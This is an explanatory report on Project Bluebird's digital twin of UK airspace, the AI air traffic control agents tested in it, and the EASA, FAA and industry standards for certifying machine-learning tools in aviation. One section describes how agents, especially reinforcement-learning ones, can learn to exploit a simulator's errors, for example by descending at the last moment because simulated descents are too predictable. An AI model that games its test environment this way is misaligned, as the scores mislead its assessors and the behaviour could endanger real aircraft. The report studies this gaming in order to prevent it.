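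Project Bluebird is building such a simulator for UK airspace, along with AI agents that decide which instructions to give aircraft. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air navigation service provider. CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* describes the original vision as the first AI system to control airspace in live trials, working with human controllers. The Turing Institute later told Karp and Iannotta, writing for *Aerospace America*, that an autonomous controller would take a very long time to regulate. The project therefore planned to see how far automation could go, then work back to nearer-term uses such as decision support.

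### The twin and the agents

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system that can be updated with data from the real one. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe a twin of the high-level airspace that controllers at the London Area Control Centre manage. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar tracks, flight plans, clearances and weather. A test on real traffic works as follows:

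1. The user chooses a recorded period and gives the agent one or more sectors to control.
2. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded flights.
3. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin stops replaying its flight and simulates it, using the physics-informed model of climbs and descents that Hodgkin and colleagues helped to develop.
4. The agent receives new positions about every six seconds and can tell the aircraft to turn, climb, descend or change speed.
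5. A simulated pilot carries out the instruction, if necessary after a delay.

By January 2026 the project had developed five mature agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew up from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon plans each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary the plans and keep the better ones. Neither is a trained neural network. Another agent uses reinforcement learning, which takes thousands of hours of simulated traffic. The twin can simulate that much traffic because it runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed.

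### How a simulator biases every agent tested in it

Suppose an aircraft is 3,000 feet above another and has to descend 4,000 feet to be 1,000 feet below it when their paths cross. If every simulated aircraft of this type descends at exactly 2,000 feet a minute, an agent can learn to give the instruction to descend two minutes before the crossing. A real aircraft that descends at 1,600 feet a minute would lose only 3,200 feet in that time and pass 200 feet below the other.

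The simulator would not reveal this error, and it might even reward it. Staying high for longer saves fuel, so the agent that waits until the last moment scores better than one that leaves a margin. If $J_{\text{sim}}(a)$ is agent $a$'s score in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}(a)$ is the score it would get with real traffic, then

$$J_{\text{sim}}(a) = J_{\text{real}}(a) + e(a)$$

where $e(a)$ is the simulator's error for that agent. If the error were the same for all agents, their ranking would still be correct. But it is largest for agents that exploit the simulator's mistakes, so choosing the highest score tends to select one of them. Reinforcement learning makes this choice repeatedly during training. More test runs would not help, because every run contains the same mistake.

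Pepper and colleagues therefore vary the simulated flights. The twin draws each aircraft's performance at random from a distribution learned from real flights. The agent receives a wind forecast, but a different wind, hidden from the agent, can move the aircraft. An agent that waits until the last moment will then sometimes fail, provided the random descents include some as slow as those in real traffic.

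The twin also does not yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Replayed aircraft do not react to the agent, so they keep arriving on schedule even if the agent lets its sector become overloaded. In reality, neighbouring controllers would slow the incoming traffic. Users have to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand.

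### The assurance case

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out an assurance case for the twin. Its top-level statement, the goal claim, is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Six context items define the terms:

- En route UK airspace means the London centre's airspace from 19,500 to 66,000 feet, with civil traffic only.
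- Basic Training means the fictional sector and simulator that NATS uses to train new controllers.
- The digital twin comprises the data, the replay function and several trajectory predictors.
- Sufficient fidelity concerns how realistically and completely the twin represents the airspace.
- Sufficient accuracy concerns how closely its outputs match measured data.
- The intended uses are training and testing AI agents, for which the twin estimates what would happen after a given course of action.

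Four strategies divide the argument into parts, each with property claims about particular features of the twin.

| Strategy | Property claims |
|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The data are relevant and realistic (P1) and of good quality (P2) |
| Virtual environment | The twin represents real data (P3), replays flights (P4) and generates artificial scenarios (P5) well enough |
| Trajectory predictor | Predictions match the training college's simulator (P6) and real flights (P7), and express uncertainty correctly (P8) |
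| AI agents | The connection preserves information (P9), and assessors can measure agents' performance (P10) and understand their plans (P11) |

Evidence supports each property claim. An assumption states something that the evidence depends on, such as the suitability of a measure, and a justification gives the reason for the assumption. A regulator who disagrees with a conclusion can therefore see which assumption to challenge.

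The strategies build on one another. Keane and colleagues compare predictions with the twin's replay of a flight, not directly with the original radar data. The replay rounds times to six-second steps, and an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile in each step. Because the prediction uses the same steps, this comparison cannot detect the rounding error. They measure that error separately, when they assess the virtual environment.

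The data pipeline also contains an example of label bias. The records may show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Listening to every radio call would take too long, so the researchers use radar to measure how long the crew waited and correct the label. This will catch long delays, but if a crew chose to descend at once, the radar track will look the same under either instruction.

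Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured. They describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. The case covers the twin's fidelity and accuracy, not its safety, because the twin is currently a research platform. Even a completed case would show only that tests in the twin are realistic enough, not that an agent that passes them is safe. Pepper and colleagues call the twin "quantitatively assured" in their conclusion, which is a stronger claim than the case makes.

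The case also assumes that the researchers can assure the twin separately from the agents, though Keane and colleagues acknowledge that the two may behave unexpectedly in combination. In the descent example, an error of 400 feet a minute may be harmless with an agent that leaves a wide margin but dangerous with one that does not, so a single threshold for "sufficient" may not suit both agents.

### From a claim about descents to its evidence

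The paper divides the claim that the predictor expresses uncertainty correctly (P8) into claims about climbs, cruise and descents, then divides those by aircraft type. One of its detailed examples is claim P8.1.1, that the predictor captures the relevant distributions for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft type in this airspace.

To support it, the researchers generate many descents and compare them with real ones that they kept out of training. They compare airspeed, rate of descent and the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent. For the last of these, let $F(t)$ be the share of real descents that finish within $t$ seconds and $G(t)$ the share of generated ones. The two measures are

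$$D = \max_t |F(t)-G(t)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad W = \int |F(t)-G(t)|\,dt$$

$D$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two curves. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount the times in one set would have to shift to match those in the other. Keane and colleagues use both because $D$ shows the largest disagreement, while $W$ is more sensitive to extreme values and has the same unit as the quantity being compared.

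For the time to the bottom of the descent, $D$ was 0.158 and $W$ was 31.8 seconds. This means that at some point the share of finished descents differed by about 16 percentage points between the two sets. The difference between the distributions would be statistically significant on a standard test with as few as 150 flights in each set. These figures alone do not show whether the difference matters, because they are consistent with an error of about 30 seconds in every descent or about three minutes in one descent out of six. The second would be much more serious for an agent that relies on a narrow margin.

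The case sets no fixed limit for failure here. It lists this as an assumption, on the grounds that a suitable limit depends on the aircraft type, the number of flights and the shape of the distribution. For now, the researchers judge whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on older ones. This is reasonable during development, but the evidence is not yet enough to establish whether the claim is true. A limit could be tied to the twin's purpose using the time-shifting method from the FAA's test of ERAM. The researchers could create artificial encounters from real descents and from generated ones, then check whether both sets break the separation minimum equally often.

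The claim about the most likely path (P7) does have a minimum threshold, which is that the twin must be more accurate than the standard BADA model. In a test on one week of traffic, the twin's average error for descending 737-800s was 27% lower than BADA's in airspeed and 44% lower in rate of descent. The error in rate of descent was still 566 feet a minute, which would exceed the vertical separation minimum if it lasted two minutes. The test week began on 1 July 2019 and the training data come from July to September 2019, so the test may include training flights. Pepper and colleagues do not report excluding them. Any overlap probably had little effect, because a simple average curve cannot memorise many individual flights, but the test does not show how the model performs in winter or with today's fleets.

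In the paper's other detailed example, the large language model GPT-5 turns written requests into practice scenarios. The claim is that it produces what the user asked for, and the threshold is 100%. The benchmarks vary the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, as well as the routes, their intersections and the duration. GPT-5 met every specification after software pointed out its mistakes. A strict threshold is easy to set because a program can check such requests exactly. The claim that the scenarios resemble real traffic needs separate evidence, since a scenario with the right number of aircraft can still be unrealistic.

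### The same twin for other uses

A different intended use changes which errors matter. If NATS used the twin to train human controllers, the case would no longer need claims about connecting AI agents. It would need claims about speech, because trainees at the college talk to people who play the pilots, whereas the twin receives instructions as data. Keane and colleagues note that scenarios made by a language model would also need assurance in regulated training. A simulator that made descents too predictable could teach trainees the same bad habit that the agent learned in the example, although trainees would later work with real traffic under supervision.

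NATS (2026) announced that it had also used a version of the twin, called BLADE, to assess applicants for trainee controller roles in autumn 2025. Applicants handled simulated traffic and were scored on safety, efficiency and completing tasks. For this use, NATS needs evidence that high scorers do better in training, and that an applicant's computer or experience with games does not distort the score. The simulated descent of a 737 probably does not have to be very realistic. NATS expects the outcomes to become clearer once these applicants have gone through training and started work.

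Live decision support would require much more. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical supervised trial in which an agent recommends clearances and a controller decides whether to issue them. The agent in this trial has already passed the examination for AI controllers, though no real agent had done so in the results published by January 2026. It received complete data in simulation, but live radar data and flight plans can be late or missing. The agent and the controller might both fail to notice, so the system would need to monitor its inputs and respond safely when they fail. The controller would also need to understand a recommendation within seconds.

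The assurance case would then have to address safety. Keane and colleagues would expect stricter thresholds, a search for ways the system fails, and measures of extreme errors instead of averages. They would also have to consider updates from live data, because a model that keeps adjusting itself is no longer the one the assessors tested, and current certification does not allow for this.

### A comparison with 31 training exercises

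Besides real airspace, the twin reproduces the simulator exercises from NATS's basic course for controllers. Pepper and colleagues tested the reproduction on all 31 practice exercises. They took logs from the college's simulator, where trainees had run each exercise 32 times, and gave the twin the same instructions at the same moments. Every six seconds they measured how far each aircraft in the twin was from its position in the log.

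College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation minimum in each direction. They believed smaller errors would hardly affect which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

However, these averages combine all aircraft, moments and runs, so they can hide a few large errors. The limits are also fairly loose. If two aircraft were each 2.5 nautical miles out of place in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by 5 nautical miles, the entire horizontal separation minimum. The twin could then show a conflict that didn't exist or miss a real one, even though both aircraft were within the limit.

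*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) separately checked individual aircraft in the three examination exercises and found average horizontal errors of 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles. The check left out aircraft that received instructions the twin does not use. In one exercise every aircraft checked stayed within the limits, and in the others 97.9% and 92.1% did. The researchers inspected those outside the limits by hand and concluded that they did not significantly change the exercise.

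This is good evidence that the twin reproduces the college's exercises, but not that it reproduces London traffic, because the comparison is with another simulator. The comparison also covers only the instructions that trainees gave. The match is less certain for combinations of turns and descents that no trainee tried, which an agent such as Falcon may use.

### An examination for AI controllers

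Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course for new controllers at NATS into Machine Basic Training, an assessment for software. The original course lasts five months and follows requirements from the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. The researchers worked with controllers and instructors in 15 workshops to decide what software should have to demonstrate.

Agents can practise on the training exercises without limit, but the examination exercises stay hidden. In the examination, an agent controls three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report. The instructor grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, each on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each area is satisfactory, and the agent passes only if all four are. The examination leaves out radio communication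 and human factors, such as how a trainee responds to mistakes.

To see whether instructors agree, the researchers had at least seven of them independently grade 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but a borderline result could still depend on which instructor grades the run.

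| Agent and date of examination | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

No agent passed the examination overall. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to passing, but it failed the most important area twice.

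The reasons for the safety grades are a strong argument for using human assessors. Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, so an automatic count of lost separations would have given both a perfect score. But controllers are also expected to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller does nothing further. If one aircraft is climbing towards another's level, for example, the controller should stop the climb 1,000 feet below it rather than rely on a later turn. The assessor found that Hawk had issued one unsafe clearance and had failed to ensure separation in six cases.

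Hawk's developers used the first reports to make it detect conflicts earlier and meet the agreed exit levels. Its later grades show real progress but may overstate it. Carvell and colleagues refer to only three examination exercises, which suggests that Hawk repeated the same ones after its developers had read detailed reports on the first attempt. Keane and colleagues mention 12 versions of the trainees' assessment, so a retest could use new ones.

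CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with NATS's Richard Cannon, describes a case in which developers had to limit how far ahead an agent planned so that it could keep up in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes the failure to limited processing power, not to the agent's method. This distinction is useful to a researcher comparing methods but less important to a provider, which needs an agent that can keep up with live traffic.

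### Failures that the examination would miss

By the 3/*n* rule, a 90-minute test without a loss of separation shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of such losses is below two an hour. A test this short is acceptable for trainees because instructors have already watched them for months, and more training follows before they control traffic alone. Assessors can also reasonably assume that a person who understands a conflict at 25,000 feet will understand the same conflict at 31,000 feet.

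Software may not generalise in this way. A learned agent can handle one arrangement of aircraft correctly and fail when a heading changes by two degrees. It can also confuse two similar call signs in its input, or act on a radar position that stopped updating a minute ago, whereas a person would probably notice that the aircraft had stopped moving. If NATS installed the same agent in ten sectors, the same error could occur in all of them, whereas ten controllers are unlikely to all make the same error. Some of the examination's criteria, such as maintaining focus when traffic levels vary, also suit people better than programs.

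The examination conditions also make software's weaknesses harder to find. Keane and colleagues note that the college simulations lack the uncertainty in aircraft performance that makes real flights diverge from predictions. Pepper and colleagues consider such simulations an incomplete basis for judging agents, because learned agents may rely on the exact paths they saw in training. The instructors' insistence on ensured separation partly compensates for this, since an agent that depends on perfect predictions should lose marks, but the instructors can only judge the situations that arise in those 90 minutes.

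Assessors may also mark down a sound solution because it is unfamiliar. Falcon's routes are highly optimised but less orderly than the techniques the college teaches, which contributed to its lower marks for controlling. The lower marks are partly justified, because a human controller taking over needs to understand the traffic quickly. But developers would introduce a bias if they later trained agents on the examiners' scores and so taught them to imitate the usual techniques even where another is safer.

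Automatic testing can cover some of these gaps. The twin already calculates a measure of ensured separation, which adds wide uncertainty margins to predicted paths. At 50 times normal speed, one computer could simulate 30,000 hours in a single sector in 25 days. If aircraft never lost separation in the simulation, the result would show that such losses occur less than once per 10,000 hours, though only in the conditions that the twin reproduces. The twin also allows developers to repeat each scenario with small changes, interrupt the radar data or make the simulated pilot misinterpret an instruction. Examiners could then concentrate on cases where the measure and their own judgement disagree.

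NATS's examination exercises are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests exactly. They can at least compare their own agents on *BluebirdATC*, an open-source digital twin that Project Bluebird has released.

### The planned shadow trial

The project's next major test, planned for 2026, is to run an agent in shadow mode on live traffic, according to Karp and Iannotta. Live data would flow one way from the control centre into the twin, where the agent would instruct simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would compare its performance with the human controllers' performance. In an earlier trial on recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector while human controllers handled the sector above it and commented on its work. The Turing Institute called the results promising but gave no figures.

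In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the shadow trial as an aim. The project had access to live data, but the twin's ability to use them was still in development. NATS (2026) presented Bluebird to visitors at its research laboratory in June. As of early October, there appears to be no published account of a completed shadow trial. The project is due to end this year, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*.

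Shadow running would test some things that recordings cannot, such as whether data arrive on time and whether the agent can keep up in heavy traffic. The researchers would also have to use weather forecasts, whereas tests on past traffic can use more accurate weather data compiled afterwards. Keane and colleagues propose alarms for stale data and for traffic outside the twin's intended conditions.

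Shadow running provides weaker evidence for an agent that controls aircraft than for a tool that makes predictions. Researchers can check a go-around warning against whether the aircraft lands. But if the agent tells an aircraft to descend and the human controller keeps it level, the real aircraft never makes that descent. The twin has to simulate it, so from then on the trial again depends on the simulator's accuracy. Each instruction that differs from the human controller's also moves the simulated traffic further from the real traffic. Researchers could reset the twin to the real positions every few minutes, but the agent would then never have to deal with the later consequences of its own decisions.

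## Proposed European rules for AI in aviation, and the standards beside them

Project Bluebird's researchers chose the claims and thresholds in their assurance case themselves. EASA is drafting common rules on the evidence a learned tool needs before anyone uses it in European aviation. It published the first part, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are technical standards that the agency issues itself, and guidance and accepted ways to comply.

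### The legal basis and the state of the proposal

EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it makes rules for AI systems with a safety function in aircraft, drones and air traffic management. The requirements do not bind air traffic service providers directly.

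The Act's article on data requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The learned runway tool is such a system, because its predictions can change how often controllers hurry crews, which can change the times that the airport records.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the aviation safety law. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk systems would begin no later than December 2027 or August 2028. For a machine-learning tool in air traffic management, the dates when the aviation rules change matter more, and EASA has not yet changed those rules.

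NPA 2025-07 is a general framework for all of aviation. A further proposal is meant to connect it to the existing regulations for each field. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the regulations to amend, which for ATM cover service providers, ground equipment and controller licensing. Until EASA makes that connection, the new specifications mainly show providers what the agency is likely to ask for.

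EASA's consultation ran for four months, until 10 March 2026, according to its list of consultations, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported three. Unmanned Airspace reported that the connecting proposal would follow in 2026. The proposal was not among the 50 entries on the first page of EASA's list on 26 July. In September, EASA (2026) described its work on AI to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, and mentioned neither a connecting proposal nor an outcome of the consultation. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* place the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

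EASA is also revising the concept paper, its technical guidance on AI. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. The agency still called it a proposed issue in its September paper, so the final version had probably not appeared by then.

### Levels of AI and limits on their use

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. The sublevels in the table follow Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. The ATM examples are illustrative.

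| Level | Division of work | ATM example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Indexing radio recordings for an archive |
| 1A | The system helps a person gather and analyse information | Warning of a possible go-around |
| 1B | The system helps a person decide | Suggesting a runway configuration |
| 2A | The system acts automatically on set tasks under human oversight | Entering spoken clearances in flight labels |
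| 2B | The system and a person work on a shared task under human oversight | An agent and a controller handling one sector |
| 3A | The system decides, and a person can override it | An agent running a sector with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | The system decides, and nobody can override it | An agent running a sector alone |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace. NASA's runway tool would fall within those levels, but the proposal would not cover it because it uses reinforcement learning. The proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules) and Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

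EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency will at first reject learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous effects. It also will not accept a lower level merely because the component is one part of a larger system.

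If EASA applies the same limits on the ground, whether a provider can use a learned tool may depend on how the provider classifies the worst effect. If it classed the effect of too short a final target distance as hazardous, the limit would rule out COAST's models, however accurate they were. Safeguards around the models would help only if they made the worst credible effect less severe.

### From intended use to data requirements

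EASA bases its rulemaking on the second issue of the concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper's objectives are therefore the best available guide to what applicants will have to show, although the final specifications may differ. Together, these objectives make up what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process until the component meets its requirements.

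The work starts with the intended use and users. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask which decisions a system may influence and what it should not be used for. For the learned runway tool, the intended user is the controller who judges the gap between two landing aircraft. An excluded use might be deciding when a maintenance vehicle can cross the runway, because the driver needs to know that the aircraft has left, and even a good prediction of when it will leave cannot confirm that.

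The applicant then defines the ODD as a set of parameters with ranges. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which can be wider. For example, the runway display has to work in snow, but the learned model's ODD can exclude snow if the display then shows a time from a fixed table.

The parameters also have to be measurable while the tool is running. One example is a speech recogniser from MLEAP, a research project that EASA commissioned to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. Slides from a project event, published by EASA (2024), list noise, place names, accents and speech rate as parameters for the recogniser's data. The slides use a sound-quality score called PESQ to represent operating conditions, with 3.8 as the acceptable score. PESQ compares a degraded recording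 with its clean original, which a live radio call doesn't have, so the tool would need another measure to detect when a call is too noisy for it.

The applicant derives data quality requirements, such as label accuracy, from the intended use and the ODD. If the runway tool's predictions have to be within three seconds, a radar that updates every four seconds is too slow to produce the labels. It can register the landing and the exit up to four seconds late each, so the recorded time between them can be wrong by almost four seconds in either direction. The developers would need a faster surveillance source before they collected any data.

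The same concern applies to software that prepares the data. EASA's September paper suggests that an AI-based tool may need no qualification (a separate demonstration that it is reliable) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the effort put into qualification should match the risk. A developer who used ATCO2's machine-generated transcripts as labels for a readback monitor might therefore have to qualify the speech recogniser that produced them.

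### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it has enough cases from every part of the ODD, and representative if each kind of case appears about as often as it will in use. These aims conflict when some conditions are rare. In 100,000 landings, perhaps 100 took place on snow. That share is representative, but 100 landings may be too few for a model to learn from. If the developers add 4,900 snow landings from another airport, snow makes up 4.8% of the data, about 48 times its real share. The added landings also reflect the other airport's runway exits and operating practices.

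Testing on this mixture gives the wrong overall error rate. If the tool is wrong on 10% of snow landings and 1% of others, its error rate is 1.43% on the mixture but 1.01% in real traffic. Developers can correct for this by measuring the error rate in each condition and weighting it by how often that condition occurs, as in Pai's formula, but they still need a separate limit for errors on snow landings.

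MLEAP looked for methods to assess both properties. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, describe the work of three organisations: Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They reviewed more than 80 sources and identified over 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They tried promising methods on small public datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation applications:

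- transcribing controllers' radio instructions
- finding lightning and dent damage in photographs of aircraft
- replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with neural networks

Belkacem and colleagues found almost no tools designed for either property, so developers have to combine general measures, such as how varied or how similar the records are. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of the 15 factors, and all of them needed experts to interpret the results. They still call the results encouraging, because the methods help to structure an assessment and the researchers had to dismiss only a few of them.

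The results were less encouraging for ATM, because the methods gave usable information about tables and images but nothing helpful about speech, the project's only application for controllers. The researchers conclude that the methods cover classification tools reasonably well and transcription tools much less well. They don't report tests on radar tracks or on sequences of controllers' decisions, so the findings may not carry over to trajectory prediction.

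Better tools would not remove the difficulty. Belkacem and colleagues point out that an objective estimate of either property requires knowing the full range of what can happen and how often it happens. An airport can check the share of snow landings in the data against its weather records, but nobody has an independent record of how often crews clear the runway quickly at a controller's request, so a developer cannot check whether the data contain the right share of these cases.

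### Independent data sets and generalisation

EASA told Halldale that the training, validation and test data must be independent of one another. Assigning whole days to each set, as COAST's developers did, prevents one source of overlap, but developers can also lose independence by using the same test set repeatedly. If they try 20 versions of the runway tool on 1,000 test landings, and every version has a true error rate of 2%, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.2% by luck, assuming the versions' errors are unrelated. They could avoid this by choosing the version on a validation set and saving the test set for a single final measurement.

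Generalisation is a model's ability to perform as well on new cases as on those it learned from. Objective LM-04 in the concept paper requires applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees". The simplest guarantee comes from the test set. If the tested model makes errors on a share $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent test cases, its true error rate $e$ satisfies, with 95% confidence,

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

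The margin is 0.9 percentage points with 20,000 test landings, but 8.7 points with 200 landings of a rare aircraft type, which is too wide to be of much use if the limit is 2%.

Other guarantees start from the training error and allow for the flexibility of the model, because a more flexible model can fit its training records without learning a general pattern. A simple textbook version is

$$e \le e_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

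where $n$ is now the number of training records and $K$ is the number of different models that training could have produced. With 200,000 training landings and a model of 100 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, the margin is 7.5 percentage points. With a million parameters it is 745 points, and since no error rate can exceed 100%, the guarantee is empty.

Belkacem and colleagues tested more refined bounds and found a similar pattern. The bounds were precise enough to increase confidence that test performance would persist for moderately sized networks in the aviation applications, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu model did not clearly improve generalisation. The researchers recommend adding other evidence, including simulated scenarios and an analysis of how the errors are distributed, because a 95% accuracy figure does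 not show where the errors fall.

Both formulas assume that future conditions will match those in which the records were collected. If the records cover rush-hour landings in which controllers hurried the crews, the guarantee is therefore valid only while controllers continue to do so.

### Monitoring in service

EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. A model may not keep learning while in use. Developers have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change, so that only assessed models are in use.

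For the runway tool, an indicator could be the average difference between actual and predicted times for each aircraft type. If individual errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the average shifts by $\Delta$, the shift equals three standard errors after about

$$n = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

landings. With $\sigma$ at 8 seconds, a new braking procedure that keeps one type on the runway 5 seconds longer would reach this alarm limit after about 23 landings. A busy type makes that many in a day. One that lands twice a week takes almost three months, during which controllers keep seeing times that are too short.

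The provider also has to decide what to do after an alarm. Weekly checks on 50 aircraft types produce about 2,600 results a year, and chance alone would push roughly three or four of them over the limit in the dangerous direction. Switching the affected type to the fixed table while staff investigate would be cautious and would reduce capacity only slightly.

### The joint EUROCAE and SAE standard

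EASA's objectives set out what applicants have to demonstrate but leave much of the method open. A joint standard is supposed to supply the missing detail. Two committees are writing it: WG-114 at EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, and G-34 at SAE, a US-based standards organisation. The standard is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. In October 2026 it was still a draft, due on 31 December.

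The committees first asked whether existing standards were enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise their earlier report, which concluded that traditional development assurance could not provide adequate confidence on its own. One reason is that engineers judge how thoroughly they have tested conventional software by measuring how much of the code their tests have run. A branch that no test has run shows that a test is missing. Every input to a neural network passes through the whole network, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. For the runway tool, one dry landing would exercise the same parameters as a landing on snow.

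Regulators can recognise an industry standard as an accepted way of meeting their rules, as EASA does with DO-278A for conventional ground software. Without a recognised standard, each applicant has to agree its method with the regulator separately. With a published standard, applicants could better predict what evidence is expected, and evidence from different suppliers would be easier to compare. How well an ODD suits a particular airport would still depend on the people who choose it.

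### The FAA's case-by-case approach and the UK

The FAA published its own roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down, because EASA wrote general guidance before approving applications, and the American one bottom-up, because the FAA prefers to learn from particular projects. Under the roadmap, the FAA adds new methods only where existing aviation methods clearly fall short. It starts with uses where errors do little harm and relies on industry standards. It also holds designers accountable for what their systems do and warns against describing AI as if it were a person.

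An early project was Recommended Cruise Level, a neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it because it only gives advice and the consequences of a poor suggestion are minor. The company gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, and how the company had collected the data and trained the model. The two sides then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance.

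The European and American authorities would ask for much the same evidence in this case, and both restrict early approvals to models that do not learn after installation. The main difference is that a European applicant can read the objectives in advance, while an American applicant negotiates them with the FAA. Negotiation can fit the evidence more closely to the tool, but other developers learn less if the details stay confidential.

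The Collins agreement is only a partial precedent for ATM. It concerns a manufacturer that needs approval for aircraft equipment, while the FAA itself provides air traffic services in the United States. Altitude advice to a crew also affects one flight at a time, whereas a biased prediction in a control centre can affect every flight of the same type until someone notices.

The UK is no longer part of EASA but has drawn on its work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation site includes EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* as a special condition, which is an extra requirement for an aircraft design with features that the normal rules do not cover. The text lists bias mitigation, completeness and representativeness as data management challenges. It applies to aircraft, so it does not specify what evidence NATS would need for a machine-learning tool for controllers.

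### Positions of industry, pilots and controllers

The regulatory team at CAE, a maker of flight simulators, spoke favourably of the proposal to Halldale and welcomed requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that CAE belongs to the group that helped EASA draft the proposal, along with the FAA, Amazon, Thales and Boeing, so CAE's support is not independent. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, want the European and American authorities to harmonise their approaches, or at least make them compatible.

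The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This position conflicts with the proposal's scope, which includes Level 2 systems that take some decisions automatically under human oversight. The ECA also considers systems whose reasoning nobody can follow unsuitable for safety-critical work, including air traffic control.

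The ECA wants developers to get pilots' collective consent before using data the pilots generate. It reasonably wants to stop employers and manufacturers from exploiting or punishing crews, but the condition could create a new data bias. COAST lacks landing weights, and the obvious source for them is the aircraft's own records. If one airline's pilots refused consent, the improved dataset would lack all of that airline's flights, which might be the ones with unusually fast approaches.

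Halldale quotes no controllers' organisation, although controllers would use many of these tools. Controllers' priorities may differ from the ECA's, since those in the SafeOPS workshops preferred training over on-screen explanations. EASA's guidance can accommodate both views, because it separates explanations for engineers and auditors from explanations for users at work.

An EASA survey of aviation professionals found moderate acceptance of AI. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports that acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7 across eight hypothetical uses and that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one. This average does not show whether the people who would work with a particular tool find it acceptable.

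### Biases that the ODD's authors did not list

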